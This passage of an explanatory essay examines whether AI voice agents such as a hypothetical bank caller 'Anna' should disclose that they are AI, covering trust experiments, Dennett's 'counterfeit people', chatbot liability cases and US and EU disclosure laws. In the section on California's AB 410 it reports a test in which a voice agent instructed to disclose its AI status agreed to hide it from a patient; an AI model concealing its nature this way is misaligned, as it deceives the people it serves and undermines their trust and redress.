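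The difference also affects how much the bank should have to tell her. Research volunteers take risks partly for the benefit of strangers, so the Belmont commission thought they might want more information than patients do. Anna's call may save the customer's own money, and she would probably be annoyed if the bank read her a consent form while a thief emptied her account. It would therefore be unreasonable to make the bank disclose everything that researchers must. But the lower standard from malpractice law, which still applies to ordinary care, requires telling people what a reasonable person would want to know. Many patients would want to know whether the voice asking about their symptoms belongs to a nurse, and telling them takes a few words.

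The bank's call also doesn't fit what the Belmont Report calls "practice", which is work designed solely to help a particular patient or client. The bank wants to limit its own fraud losses and save on staff too, and the customer can't tell which of these aims explains why an AI is calling.

The comparison with research gives less support to non-disclosure because no ethics board reviews the decision. Researchers who want to conceal something need a board to agree that the concealment is necessary and the risk small. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review. When a bank decides that Anna needn't disclose that it is an AI, its own employees usually make that decision.

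## Whether undisclosed AI damages trust

Even if the customer validly consented to the freeze, she may trust the bank less when her grandson tells her that Anna is software. The betrayal argument against silence concerns this damage to her relationship with the bank. She may also be warier of the next stranger who phones, human or not. The common-stock argument concerns this broader trust, which all callers rely on, including people who have never used a voice agent. The finding that honest disclosure also lowers trust complicates both arguments.

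### What the person on the line trusts

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours relied on his punctual daily walk as they might on a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. On Baier's account, to trust someone is to depend on their good will, which is why trust can be betrayed.

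In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness. People may trust a fraudster and distrust an honest bank. O'Neill therefore thought we should want well-placed trust, not simply more of it. She also thought deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

When Anna, the bank's AI voice, calls a customer, the customer may trust the voice, the bank or the telephone as a channel. If the customer thinks Anna is a human member of the fraud team, she depends on the goodwill of a person who doesn't exist. She can still rely on the software, and may be right to. The bank can betray her because it has staff who can care about her money or fail to. Trusting the telephone means assuming, usually without thinking about it, that the voices on it belong to people who are roughly who they say they are.

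A bad experience with the voice can reduce trust in the deployer. Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that people trust a brand less when they share information with an AI than when they share it with a human.

### Discovery as betrayal

The betrayal argument is that some customers will find out that Anna is an AI and feel that the bank deceived them, and that the bank will then lose more of their trust than it would have lost by telling them at the start of the call.

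The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, described in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). The experiments mainly measured how much trust people lose when they disclose that they used AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, which Schilke called "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". These examples involve people or firms using AI for their own work, so they are only a rough guide to how people would react to an AI that speaks for a bank.

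How far the argument reaches depends on how much worse exposure is, and on how many customers find out. Suppose that disclosure costs the bank an amount of trust D with each customer, that exposure costs E, and that a share p of customers discover the truth. Silence then costs p × E on average, which is less than the cost of disclosure whenever

p < D ÷ E

If customers who discover an undisclosed AI lose twice as much trust as those who are told up front, the bank keeps more trust by staying silent as long as fewer than half its customers find out. The betrayal argument is therefore weakest against the deployers who hide their agents best. Their success is still wrong under O'Neill's distinction, because they have kept their customers' trust without giving them any better reason for it.

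In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested what happens when a company falsely denies using AI. They asked 401 American adults to imagine buying health insurance from a company that either said it used AI or said it didn't. In the scenario, the customer fell ill months later, received a smaller payment than expected, and learned whether AI had calculated it. Participants rated their sense of betrayal, attitude to the company and intention to renew on seven-point scales.

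| What the insurer said and did | Betrayal | Attitude | Intention to renew |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Denied using AI but used it | 5.51 | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Admitted using AI | 5.06 | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Claimed to use AI but didn't | 5.20 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Truthfully said it used no AI | 4.37 | 3.39 | 3.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found a large difference between an insurer that falsely denied using AI and one that truthfully denied it. For a bank that already uses AI, the more useful comparison is between denying it and admitting it. Betrayal was 0.45 points higher when the insurer falsely denied using AI than when it admitted it. The published averages and standard deviations suggest that this gap is real (p is about 0.01 on an ordinary t-test), but that the gap in intention to renew is negligible. Most of the extra betrayal came with using AI rather than lying about it, since the insurer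 that admitted using AI scored 0.69 points higher than the one that truthfully said it used none.

This insurer lied, and the AI determined how much money a sick person received. The scenario is closest to a call in which Anna flatly denies being an AI. It is less informative about a bank that doesn't disclose its AI, whose customer may feel foolish rather than betrayed, or may not mind at all.

No published experiment appears to have let people finish a phone call, told them the caller was an AI, and then measured their trust in the deployer. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, came close using text chats. The researchers told participants afterwards that one of their chat partners had been an AI, and asked whether they were surprised and whether knowing would have changed their responses. But participants had answered the trust questions before they were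 told, so the study didn't measure how finding out affected their trust.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with a manipulative AI agent and learned its hidden incentive at the end. Their trust in AI in general fell, whether or not they had also seen disclosures of the manipulation. This is evidence that one agent's conduct can reduce trust in other agents, but it may not apply to Anna's customer, who would learn that Anna was an AI rather than that she had a hidden motive. The customer might also forgive the bank more easily if the freeze had saved her money.

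### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the common-stock argument famous. His 2023 Atlantic essay, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, compared AI systems that pass as human with forged money, and its subtitle calls making such systems "an immoral act of vandalism". In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted the law to forbid making them.

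Forged money harms more people than the one left holding the note. Once forgeries are common, shopkeepers inspect every note and refuse some good ones. Applied to the telephone, the argument goes:

1. Almost anybody can make a machine that passes for a person.
2. People can't reliably pick out the machines.
3. They will therefore discount every voice, including human ones.
4. This loss is serious enough to justify a legal duty on those who deploy the machines.

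The claim about making AI voices that pass as human is largely true. A commercial tool can clone a voice, and Gausen and colleagues describe a steady loss of the cues people once used to tell whether they were dealing with a machine. The claim about detecting these voices holds for short clips. It was weaker for whole conversations in 2025, when listeners still identified most of the systems in Li and colleagues' game, but the systems have improved since then.

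Undisclosed AI doesn't necessarily lead to general suspicion. People who can't tell machines from humans might go on trusting every voice and become too gullible instead. Dennett feared this at least as much as suspicion. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) quotes his prediction that counterfeit people would exploit our fears and lead us into "acquiescing to our own subjugation". One scam call also suggests that the habit of trusting a voice is hard to break. *The influence of AI on trust in human interaction* (University of Gothenburg) describes a would-be scammer who thought he had phoned an elderly man but had reached a computer playing recorded loops. He listened patiently to its rambling stories for a long time.

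The seriousness of the loss is also open to dispute. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist, and the essay's warnings about democracy concern much larger harms than a frozen bank account. The comparison with money is imperfect too. A forged note is worthless because the central bank didn't issue it, whereas the customer's bank did authorise Anna and the freeze works, so only the person is counterfeit. If Anna discloses that it is an AI, nothing about the call is counterfeit, so Dennett's argument supports a disclosure duty better than it supports a ban on voice agents.

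### Human callers under suspicion

Experiments on written messages show that merely suspecting that AI wrote a message can lower trust. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the profiles of hosts who rent out their homes. Participants trusted the hosts about equally whether they thought people or AI had written all the profiles. When they thought the set was mixed, they had less trust in hosts whose profiles they suspected AI had written. Telephone calls now also come from a mix of people and AI.

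Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) found something similar in live text chats where software suggested replies. People who used the suggestions came across as more cooperative, but people came across worse when their partners suspected them of using suggestions, whether or not the suspicion was correct.

The evidence that callers suspect human phone staff of being AI is mostly anecdotal. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* retells Bloomberg's interviews with call centre workers. Jessica Lindsey, who takes calls for American Express, coughs or giggles to show that she is human, which is poor proof now that designers can add such sounds to AI voices. Some callers shout at her and hang up anyway. A colleague named Seth estimated that someone asks him about once a week whether he is an AI. One customer questioned him for 20 minutes about things like his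 hobbies.

These stories don't show that undisclosed AI caused the suspicion. According to Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*, many of the callers had just struggled through an automated menu, and the workers had to read from scripts that would make anyone sound mechanical. The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) likewise describes frustrated customers who vent at human agents. Customers who get no help from an automated system may be angry at the next person they speak to, even if the system disclosed that it was AI.

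Lavan and colleagues' listeners doubted real voices more when good clones were mixed in, which is the clearest experimental sign of spillover in voices. This shows doubt about who is speaking, but not yet distrust of the speaker's motives. Even so, that doubt already does harm if a nurse has to spend the first minute of a call proving that she is a real person.

A disclosure duty could help human callers by making listeners more confident that the caller is human. Suppose that 70 of every 100 human-sounding calls come from people and 30 from machines. If no machine discloses, a listener should be 70% confident that the caller is human. If 27 of the machines disclose at the start, 73 calls remain in which nobody mentions AI, and 70 of those come from people. A listener who hears no disclosure should then be about 96% confident (70 ÷ 73) that the caller is human, even though the human callers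 have done nothing differently.

By the same arithmetic, people who talk to one of the three machines that still pass as human will have better reason than before to believe that they are talking to a person. Fraudsters will probably run most of those machines. A disclosure duty can therefore let people assume again that an ordinary voice is human, while making it more dangerous to treat a human-sounding voice as a sign of honesty.

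European Scientist's *Can AI affect our trust in other people* reports another possible remedy from Ivarsson and Lindwall, the Swedish researchers who discussed the patient scammer. They wonder whether AI should have fluent voices that are still clearly synthetic. Listeners could then tell throughout the call that they were hearing an AI, even if they missed the first sentence. But such a voice might lose some of the benefits that the freight experiment found in a natural manner.

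### When honesty lowers trust

Disclosure often reduces trust, which complicates both arguments. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tried to explain why. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in him averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

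Schilke and Reimann think disclosure first makes the director's conduct seem unusual, which then leads people to question his commitment and authenticity. The experiment shows that disclosure lowered all of these ratings, but not that one drop caused the next. If the explanation is right, the penalty may shrink as AI becomes ordinary. Even now, the penalty isn't universal. In their other study, they asked 130 people about a manager who told an acquaintance that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 had no concerns about whether that use was appropriate.

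Having an AI make a call can make a person seem less committed, even when the AI is disclosed. *Something Not Human Phoned Our Company* (Kim, 2026) describes a Korean recruiter who had texted applicants about interviews and then took a call from a voice that introduced itself as one applicant's AI assistant. It asked whether the interview could be rescheduled. The recruiter wasn't deceived, but thought worse of the applicant for not bothering to phone in person. Others on the forum where the recruiter shared the story replied that the applicant might simply be good at using AI.

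Softer wording may not prevent the loss of trust. In Schilke and Reimann's earlier experiments, trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. A hospital whose agent adds that "a nurse reads every answer" would therefore probably lose some trust compared with staying silent, though it may lose less than with a bare disclosure. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every disclosure of AI use lowered news readers' trust.

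These experiments mostly compare people who learn about the AI with people who never do. The second group's higher trust is an odd standard for judging disclosure because it depends on their not knowing about the AI, just as a bank could raise trust by hiding its complaints record.

### Harm or correct calibration

Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, apply calibration to systems like Anna. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Disclosure does harm if it makes people distrust a reliable agent, but helps if they had been trusting the agent too much.

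Some of the lost trust looks like prejudice against AI. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them, so it was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely by itself, so a more specific label might have misled them less.

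Doubts about accuracy can't fully explain the loss of trust, either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that trust falls less among people who like AI or have confidence in its accuracy. But it still falls among those who consider AI highly accurate, according to the summary of a talk on this research, MSI's *The AI Usage Conundrum*. They must be objecting to something else, such as a lack of effort or sincerity, and that objection may be reasonable. A worker who finds out that her boss used ChatGPT to write a colleague's dismissal letter learns something about her boss, even if the boss would have written the same letter without it.

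In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people received replies from a human or an AI, with labels that were sometimes false, so that the effect of the reply could be separated from the effect of believing who wrote it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. The label caused people to underrate good replies if feeling heard means that the reply captures what they said, but it corrected a mistake if feeling heard means that somebody listened. A patient who confides in an AI he believes is a nurse may want both, and measuring the AI's accuracy cannot show whether anyone listened.

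For Anna's call, a bank could test whether disclosure makes customers' confidence in the freeze more accurate. It could randomly vary whether Anna discloses that it is an AI, ask customers how confident they are that the freeze is justified, and later check how often it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers are 95% confident on average when Anna doesn't disclose and 80% when it does. If 82% of the freezes turn out to be justified, disclosure has brought confidence much closer to the actual rate. If 97% do, it has made customers too suspicious. Trust falls by 15 points in both cases, so the fall alone can't show whether disclosure did harm.

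A stronger version of the experiment would also vary how careful the agent is. If disclosure helps people judge, it should lower their trust in a careless agent more than in a careful one. If it lowers trust in both equally, people are probably reacting to the word "AI". Customers would need to be able to notice the difference during the call, for example by whether the agent gets the payment amount right. The bank should also record what customers do next, because a customer who rings back on the number on her card has become more careful without refusing the bank's help.

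Even if customers distrust disclosed AI only out of prejudice, deployers who disclose lose trust, while those who stay silent keep it until someone exposes them. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that any mandatory disclosure needs robust enforcement. Otherwise, a bank whose agent says it is an AI loses customers to a rival whose agent says only that its name is Emma.

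## Who answers for what the voice says

Trust matters most before anything goes wrong. When something does go wrong, the customer needs someone at the bank to explain what happened, answer her objections and correct the mistake. A bank that does this is accountable to her, even if she no longer trusts it.

Legal liability is separate from accountability. A bank is liable if a court could order it to compensate a customer or change what it does. When a branch manager refunds a late fee out of goodwill, the bank is accountable without any finding of liability. A bank may also be liable without being accountable, for example when it owes money to a customer who gives up because she can't work out whom to complain to.

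The accountability argument for disclosure starts with that second customer. If she thinks a person called her, she will look for someone who doesn't exist.

### The deployer is liable either way

The obvious objection is that the bank is responsible for what Anna says whether or not Anna discloses that it is an AI. The best-known case supporting this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim over an air fare decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

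After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

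The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

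The *Moffatt* decision is weak authority on its own. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal scholars that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might do better.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since reached a similar result, ruling in May 2026 against a cosmetic clinic whose directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The clinic's chatbot had told an enquirer that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then gave them two more specialist titles that don't exist. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. In the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously,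 that an outside firm had built it, and that its source material contained no false titles. The court held that the chatbot was simply a technical means for the clinic to talk to patients. The clinic evidently controlled it, because a new instruction and a keyword filter had stopped the false answers. The clinic also had to answer for the firm it had hired. On this reasoning, a bank couldn't avoid responsibility by sending its customer to Anna's provider.

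The Hamm court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims, which is different from compensating a patient who believed them. The judgment was also not yet final in June 2026, when *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) noted that the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Still, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the judgment and the Canadian case as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to any other text on a company's website.

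Two weeks after Hamm, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google because AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, because the court treated the summary as Google's own statement. A Berlin court ruled within days. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the debate over AI search as still emerging.

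All these cases concern written text, and no court appears to have ruled yet on what a voice agent said. The same reasoning should apply to voice agents, since the bank controls Anna at least as much as the clinic controlled its chatbot. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues more generally that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it does human staff.

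So the objection is largely right about liability. Not disclosing that the voice is an AI may even weaken the bank's position in court, because a customer's reliance is easy to call reasonable when she thought she was talking to a trained employee.

It is less convincing about accountability. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem. The airline later pointed to a $200 coupon it had offered. Moffatt got an explanation within three months but had to wait another year and win a case to get the money. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Anna's customer would have only a telephone call to rely on. Moffatt had spoken to an airline representative by telephone on the day of the first booking, but the tribunal had no evidence that the representative had said anything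 about claims after travel.

### What the customer can do if she knows

A customer who knows that Anna is an AI can watch for the mistakes that AI makes. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* describes one of them, confabulation, in which a system that lacks the answer makes up a plausible one and states it as confidently as a real company policy. A human clerk who didn't know might hesitate or go and check. Voice agents can also mishear amounts or mistake an "ok" for agreement, as they did in the Spanish freight tests. A customer who knew this could ask Anna to repeat what it had recorded and to send any promise in writing.

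The word "AI" conveys all this only to people who already know how AI goes wrong. The Hamm court thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they see machines as less prone to error. The court cited no study, and in the experiments on trust, AI labels more often lowered people's confidence. But if the court is right about some customers, telling them only that the voice is AI could make them less careful. It would be more useful to tell Anna's customer, "I sometimes mishear amounts, so I'll read this back to you."

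Disclosure can also stop people from assuming that the voice has a licence or discretion that it lacks. A patient who thinks a nurse has called may take "that doesn't sound serious" as the judgment of a trained professional who could lose her licence for getting it wrong. In the bank's case, a human fraud officer might be able to let the rent go out before freezing the account, while Anna may only be able to freeze it or leave it open. If Anna says that an exception isn't possible, the customer may think that someone has considered her circumstances and refused.

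This advantage is easy to overstate, because many human call centre staff also work from scripts and have no discretion. The customer needs to know what the caller can't decide and who can, and she doesn't learn either from hearing that the caller is an AI.

### A complaint about Anna

Suppose the customer asks, before agreeing to the freeze, whether her rent will still go out on Thursday. Anna says a freeze doesn't affect regular payments, but the bank has no such policy. The suspicious payment turns out to be a deposit for a holiday, the rent bounces, and her landlord charges a late fee. On Friday she goes to her branch.

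If Anna never disclosed that it was an AI, the bank may end up investigating something that didn't happen. The customer will say that a woman called Anna from the fraud team promised her the rent was safe, but the clerk will find no Anna in the staff directory. Since criminals often pose as a bank's fraud team, the clerk may sensibly conclude that one of them made the call, and spend the next half hour helping the customer change her passwords. Or the clerk may decide that the customer misunderstood, because nobody trained in the fraud team would say such a thing.

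If Anna disclosed that it was an AI, the customer can say, "Your AI told me on Tuesday that my rent would go out." The clerk then has a reason to look for the recording, and can't dismiss her account on the assumption that bank staff would know not to promise this. The customer can also ask more useful questions, such as whether a person reviewed the payment before the call, what information the bank had given Anna about regular payments, and whether Anna has told other customers the same thing. The same software could have given hundreds of people this false assurance, whereas a clerk's slip may affect only one.

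The bank could get much of this benefit without disclosure if it kept good records. It knows her account number and when it called her, and it could tell branch staff who "Anna" is. It might explain the software's mistake better than a clerk's, because it may have records of what the software did, while a clerk may not remember the call. At a well-run bank, disclosure might save the customer only an awkward half hour.

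Disclosure matters more when the records are poor or when the complaint leaves the bank. A regulator who receives complaints about Anna, Emma and Tom can't tell three careless employees from three pieces of software unless the customers knew which they were talking to. Disclosure may also help a customer prove her case. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal drew an adverse inference against the airline, meaning it assumed that evidence the airline should have produced but didn't would not have helped its case. That evidence concerned the price of a bereavement fare, but a customer could argue the same about a missing recording. She will find it easier to ask for the recording if she knows that an automated system made the call and probably logged it.

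### The right to reach a human

Disclosure does little for a customer who can't act on it. If Anna says it is an AI, the customer asks for a person, and Anna replies that none is available, the customer knows she is talking to an AI but still can't reach a person. In a press release from the Austrian party SPÖ (2026), its MEP Elisabeth Grossmann describes air passengers who seek compensation for a cancelled flight and get caught in an endless chatbot loop until many give up. Those passengers presumably know they are dealing with a chatbot.

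A right to reach a human depends on disclosure, because a customer who thinks she is already talking to a human has no reason to use it. Customers therefore need both. The human also needs access to the record of the call and enough authority to lift the freeze and refund the fee, rather than only apologise.

European law already contains some rights of this kind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services that people buy at a distance, and its rules have applied since 19 June 2026. If a trader uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advice (automated financial advice), the consumer can ask for human intervention. A European Parliament summary describes the purpose as helping consumers understand how the contract would affect their finances. The right applies before the consumer signs and, where justified, afterwards, according to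 Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance*. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* describes Ireland's version as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot.

This probably doesn't help Anna's customer, who isn't buying anything, and a bank could argue that a telephone call is not an online tool. The loan renewal calls in the first disclosure experiment would fit better, because those customers were deciding whether to take on a contract, but the objection about telephone calls would remain.

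Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* lists two other sources of protection, the Consumer Credit Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If no human reviewed the suspicious payment, the customer might use the GDPR to demand a human review. The bank could reply that a short freeze isn't significant enough, or that the decision was hers because she agreed to it. This protection depends on who made the decision, so it would be the same if a human employee had phoned to read out the software's decision.

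Consumers may also gain a broader right to a human contact person. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation on unfair commercial practices. According to the SPÖ press release, the proposal includes this right, which Grossmann welcomed because "a chatbot must not become the gatekeeper of our consumer rights". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions and that the rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

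### Disclosure as a shield

Disclosure could also make the customer worse off by helping the bank shift blame to her. If Anna opens with "I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please check anything important," and the customer's rent payment later bounces, the bank can say that it warned her.

Companies have already tried versions of this defence and lost. Air Canada argued that its chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Neither side claimed that Moffatt, the customer, had been chatting with an employee, and the tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the answer, so knowing that the speaker was a machine didn't defeat the claim.

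The German clinic argued that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court replied that the clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted its answers. Google told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. LG München I (2026) held that the chance to check a statement doesn't normally free the speaker from liability for it. The court added that Google's summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

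These rulings leave companies some room for a stronger defence. The Munich court noted that Google's summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a deployer that gives a prominent warning could try to argue that its case is different. Air Canada lost its argument about contract terms because it didn't produce the terms, which a bank would do. The Hamm court also left open whether a company is liable for errors that a user provokes with a leading question, and an anxious customer may well ask one, such as "My rent will still go out, won't it?"

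The advice to check is especially weak on the telephone. Moffatt could have clicked a link, but Anna's customer can only ring the bank, where Anna may answer. If the bank thinks someone should check what Anna says, it is best placed to do it. Before the freeze takes effect, the bank could text the customer its terms, including which payments won't go out, and the number of a person who can change them.

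The disclosure can also protect the bank without a court case. A customer who remembers the warning may blame herself and never complain, and few people would pursue a late fee for 15 months, the time between Moffatt's booking and the tribunal's order. Lawmakers could remove much of this danger by stating in any disclosure duty that telling people they are talking to an AI is no defence to a claim about what the AI told them. The bank would then have to say the same in its opening line or its complaints policy, since a customer who doesn't know the rule may still blame herself.

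## American statutes that require bots to identify themselves

In the United States, the bank's duty to disclose that Anna is an AI depends mainly on state law, and the conditions vary by state. Under California's 2018 bot law, the duty depends on the deployer's intent. In other states, it depends on whether the conversation concerns a sale, whether a reasonable person might take the agent for a human, whether the customer asks, or whether a clinic is using AI to discuss a patient's health. In the original call, nobody at the bank is lying about the payment, the customer isn't buying anything, and she never asks who is speaking, so several of these laws don't require the bank to tell her.

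### Intent to mislead in California

California's BOT Act has applied since July 2019. On the wording given in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a deployer breaks it only if four things are true:

1. It uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
2. It intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. Its purpose is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
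4. It does this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A deployer risks a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation unless it clearly and conspicuously discloses that it is using a bot, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

The requirement of deception about content narrows the Act a great deal. A lender that has its agent pass as human to sell more loans intends to mislead customers about who is calling. But if the agent describes the loan accurately, the lender can argue that it deceived nobody about the content of the call. A prosecutor could reply that the speaker's identity is part of the content, but on that reading the content requirement would add almost nothing to the identity requirement. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that the necessary facts may often be hard to prove.

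The word "online" probably excludes ordinary telephone calls. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025), it means "appearing on any public-facing Internet Web site, Web application, or digital application". This definition concerns where a communication appears, which would weaken a prosecutor's argument that calls are covered because many travel over the internet. The Act also defines a bot as an automated online account with "actions or posts", which describes a fake profile on a social network much better than a voice on a landline. A voice agent inside a bank's app would be a closer case. California has a separate rule for machines that dial numbers and play recorded messages, which suggests that its legislators treated telephone calls as a different subject.

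Even if a court read "online" broadly, the bank isn't trying to sell the customer anything, and Anna tells her the truth about the payment.

AB 410, a 2025 California bill, would have removed the need to prove intent. Under the amended version, anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it disclosed at first contact that it was a bot, answered truthfully when asked whether it was one, and didn't try to mislead people about what it was. The duty would have applied whatever the conversation was about, as long as a reasonable person could believe the bot was human.

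The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered telephone calls as well as websites. Its analysis recounts WIRED's test of a Bland AI agent in a mock call from a dermatology office. The agent had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it readily agreed to hide this from the patient when the tester said the patient might feel uncomfortable. The amended bill still defined a bot as an "online account or application", however, and a court would have had to decide whether that definition covers software that makes phone calls.

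The campaign group Oakland Privacy opposed AB 410 because it thought the 2018 Act was right to single out malicious bots. The group defended anonymity on the internet and expected whistleblowers to use bots one day. That concern hardly applies to a bank, which has to identify itself if it wants the customer to trust the call. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back, and it never became law.

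### Sales and votes in New Jersey

New Jersey's law, in force since July 2020, covers similar subjects to California's but omits the elements that are hardest to prove. According to summaries by Orrick and DLA Piper, it applies regardless of the deployer's intention. It requires clear disclosure at the outset from anyone who uses an online bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or to seek support for a candidate, a party or a public question in an election.

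Requiring disclosure at the start stops a seller from waiting, as the loan chatbot sometimes did, until customers have decided. The fine is up to $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each later one.

But the law also defines a bot as an automated online account, so it's equally unclear whether it covers telephone calls. It wouldn't cover Anna's call anyway, because a fraud check involves no selling or advertising. It would cover a campaign's bot that chats with voters on a website, but the campaign might avoid the duty by having the bot telephone them instead.

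### When a reasonable person might be misled

Since September 2025, Maine has prohibited businesses from using an AI chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the business clearly notifies them that they aren't. According to DLA Piper, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the bot actually misled or injured anyone.

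Anna probably falls under this law. A voice agent is computer technology, a bank deals with its customers in the course of trade, and listeners often mistake good synthetic voices for human ones. The bank's best defence would be that it isn't trading with a customer when it checks a payment. That seems strained, because these checks are part of the service that comes with the account.

California adopted a similar test in AB 1609, which became law on 28 September 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) covers private businesses that provide goods and services to customers and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. They may never represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial and not human if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled".

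This is an obviousness exception, so the business owes no disclosure where a reasonable person would already know they are dealing with an AI. Maine's test is similar, although "may mislead" is easier to satisfy than "likely". Both duties could shrink as people get used to AI callers. If most bank calls came from machines, a bank could argue that a reasonable person no longer assumes the voice is human, even if a 74-year-old who had never used a chatbot still did.

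The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) explains why the new duty doesn't depend on intent. The BOT Act predates modern generative AI, and the committee considered today's customer service chatbots inherently capable of deceiving people, whatever the business intends. The staff at Anna's bank may never have discussed whether customers would take Anna for a person, but that would be no excuse under AB 1609.

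The Act clearly covers telephone calls. It refers to businesses that serve customers "through telephonic means" and requires disclosure in the medium the chatbot uses, so Anna would have to say it aloud. A notice on the bank's website wouldn't be enough. But the Act sets no deadline for the disclosure within the call. A bank that waited until after the freeze could claim to have complied, though a prosecutor could reasonably answer that a disclosure isn't clear and conspicuous if it comes too late for the customer to use.

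An earlier draft, from March, went further. It required a voice agent to give the disclosure audibly, repeat it on request and keep it readily accessible throughout the conversation, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). The Chamber doubted that repeating a clear disclosure would help anyone, but people do miss the first sentence of a call, especially when they are wondering who is calling, and they can't reread it.

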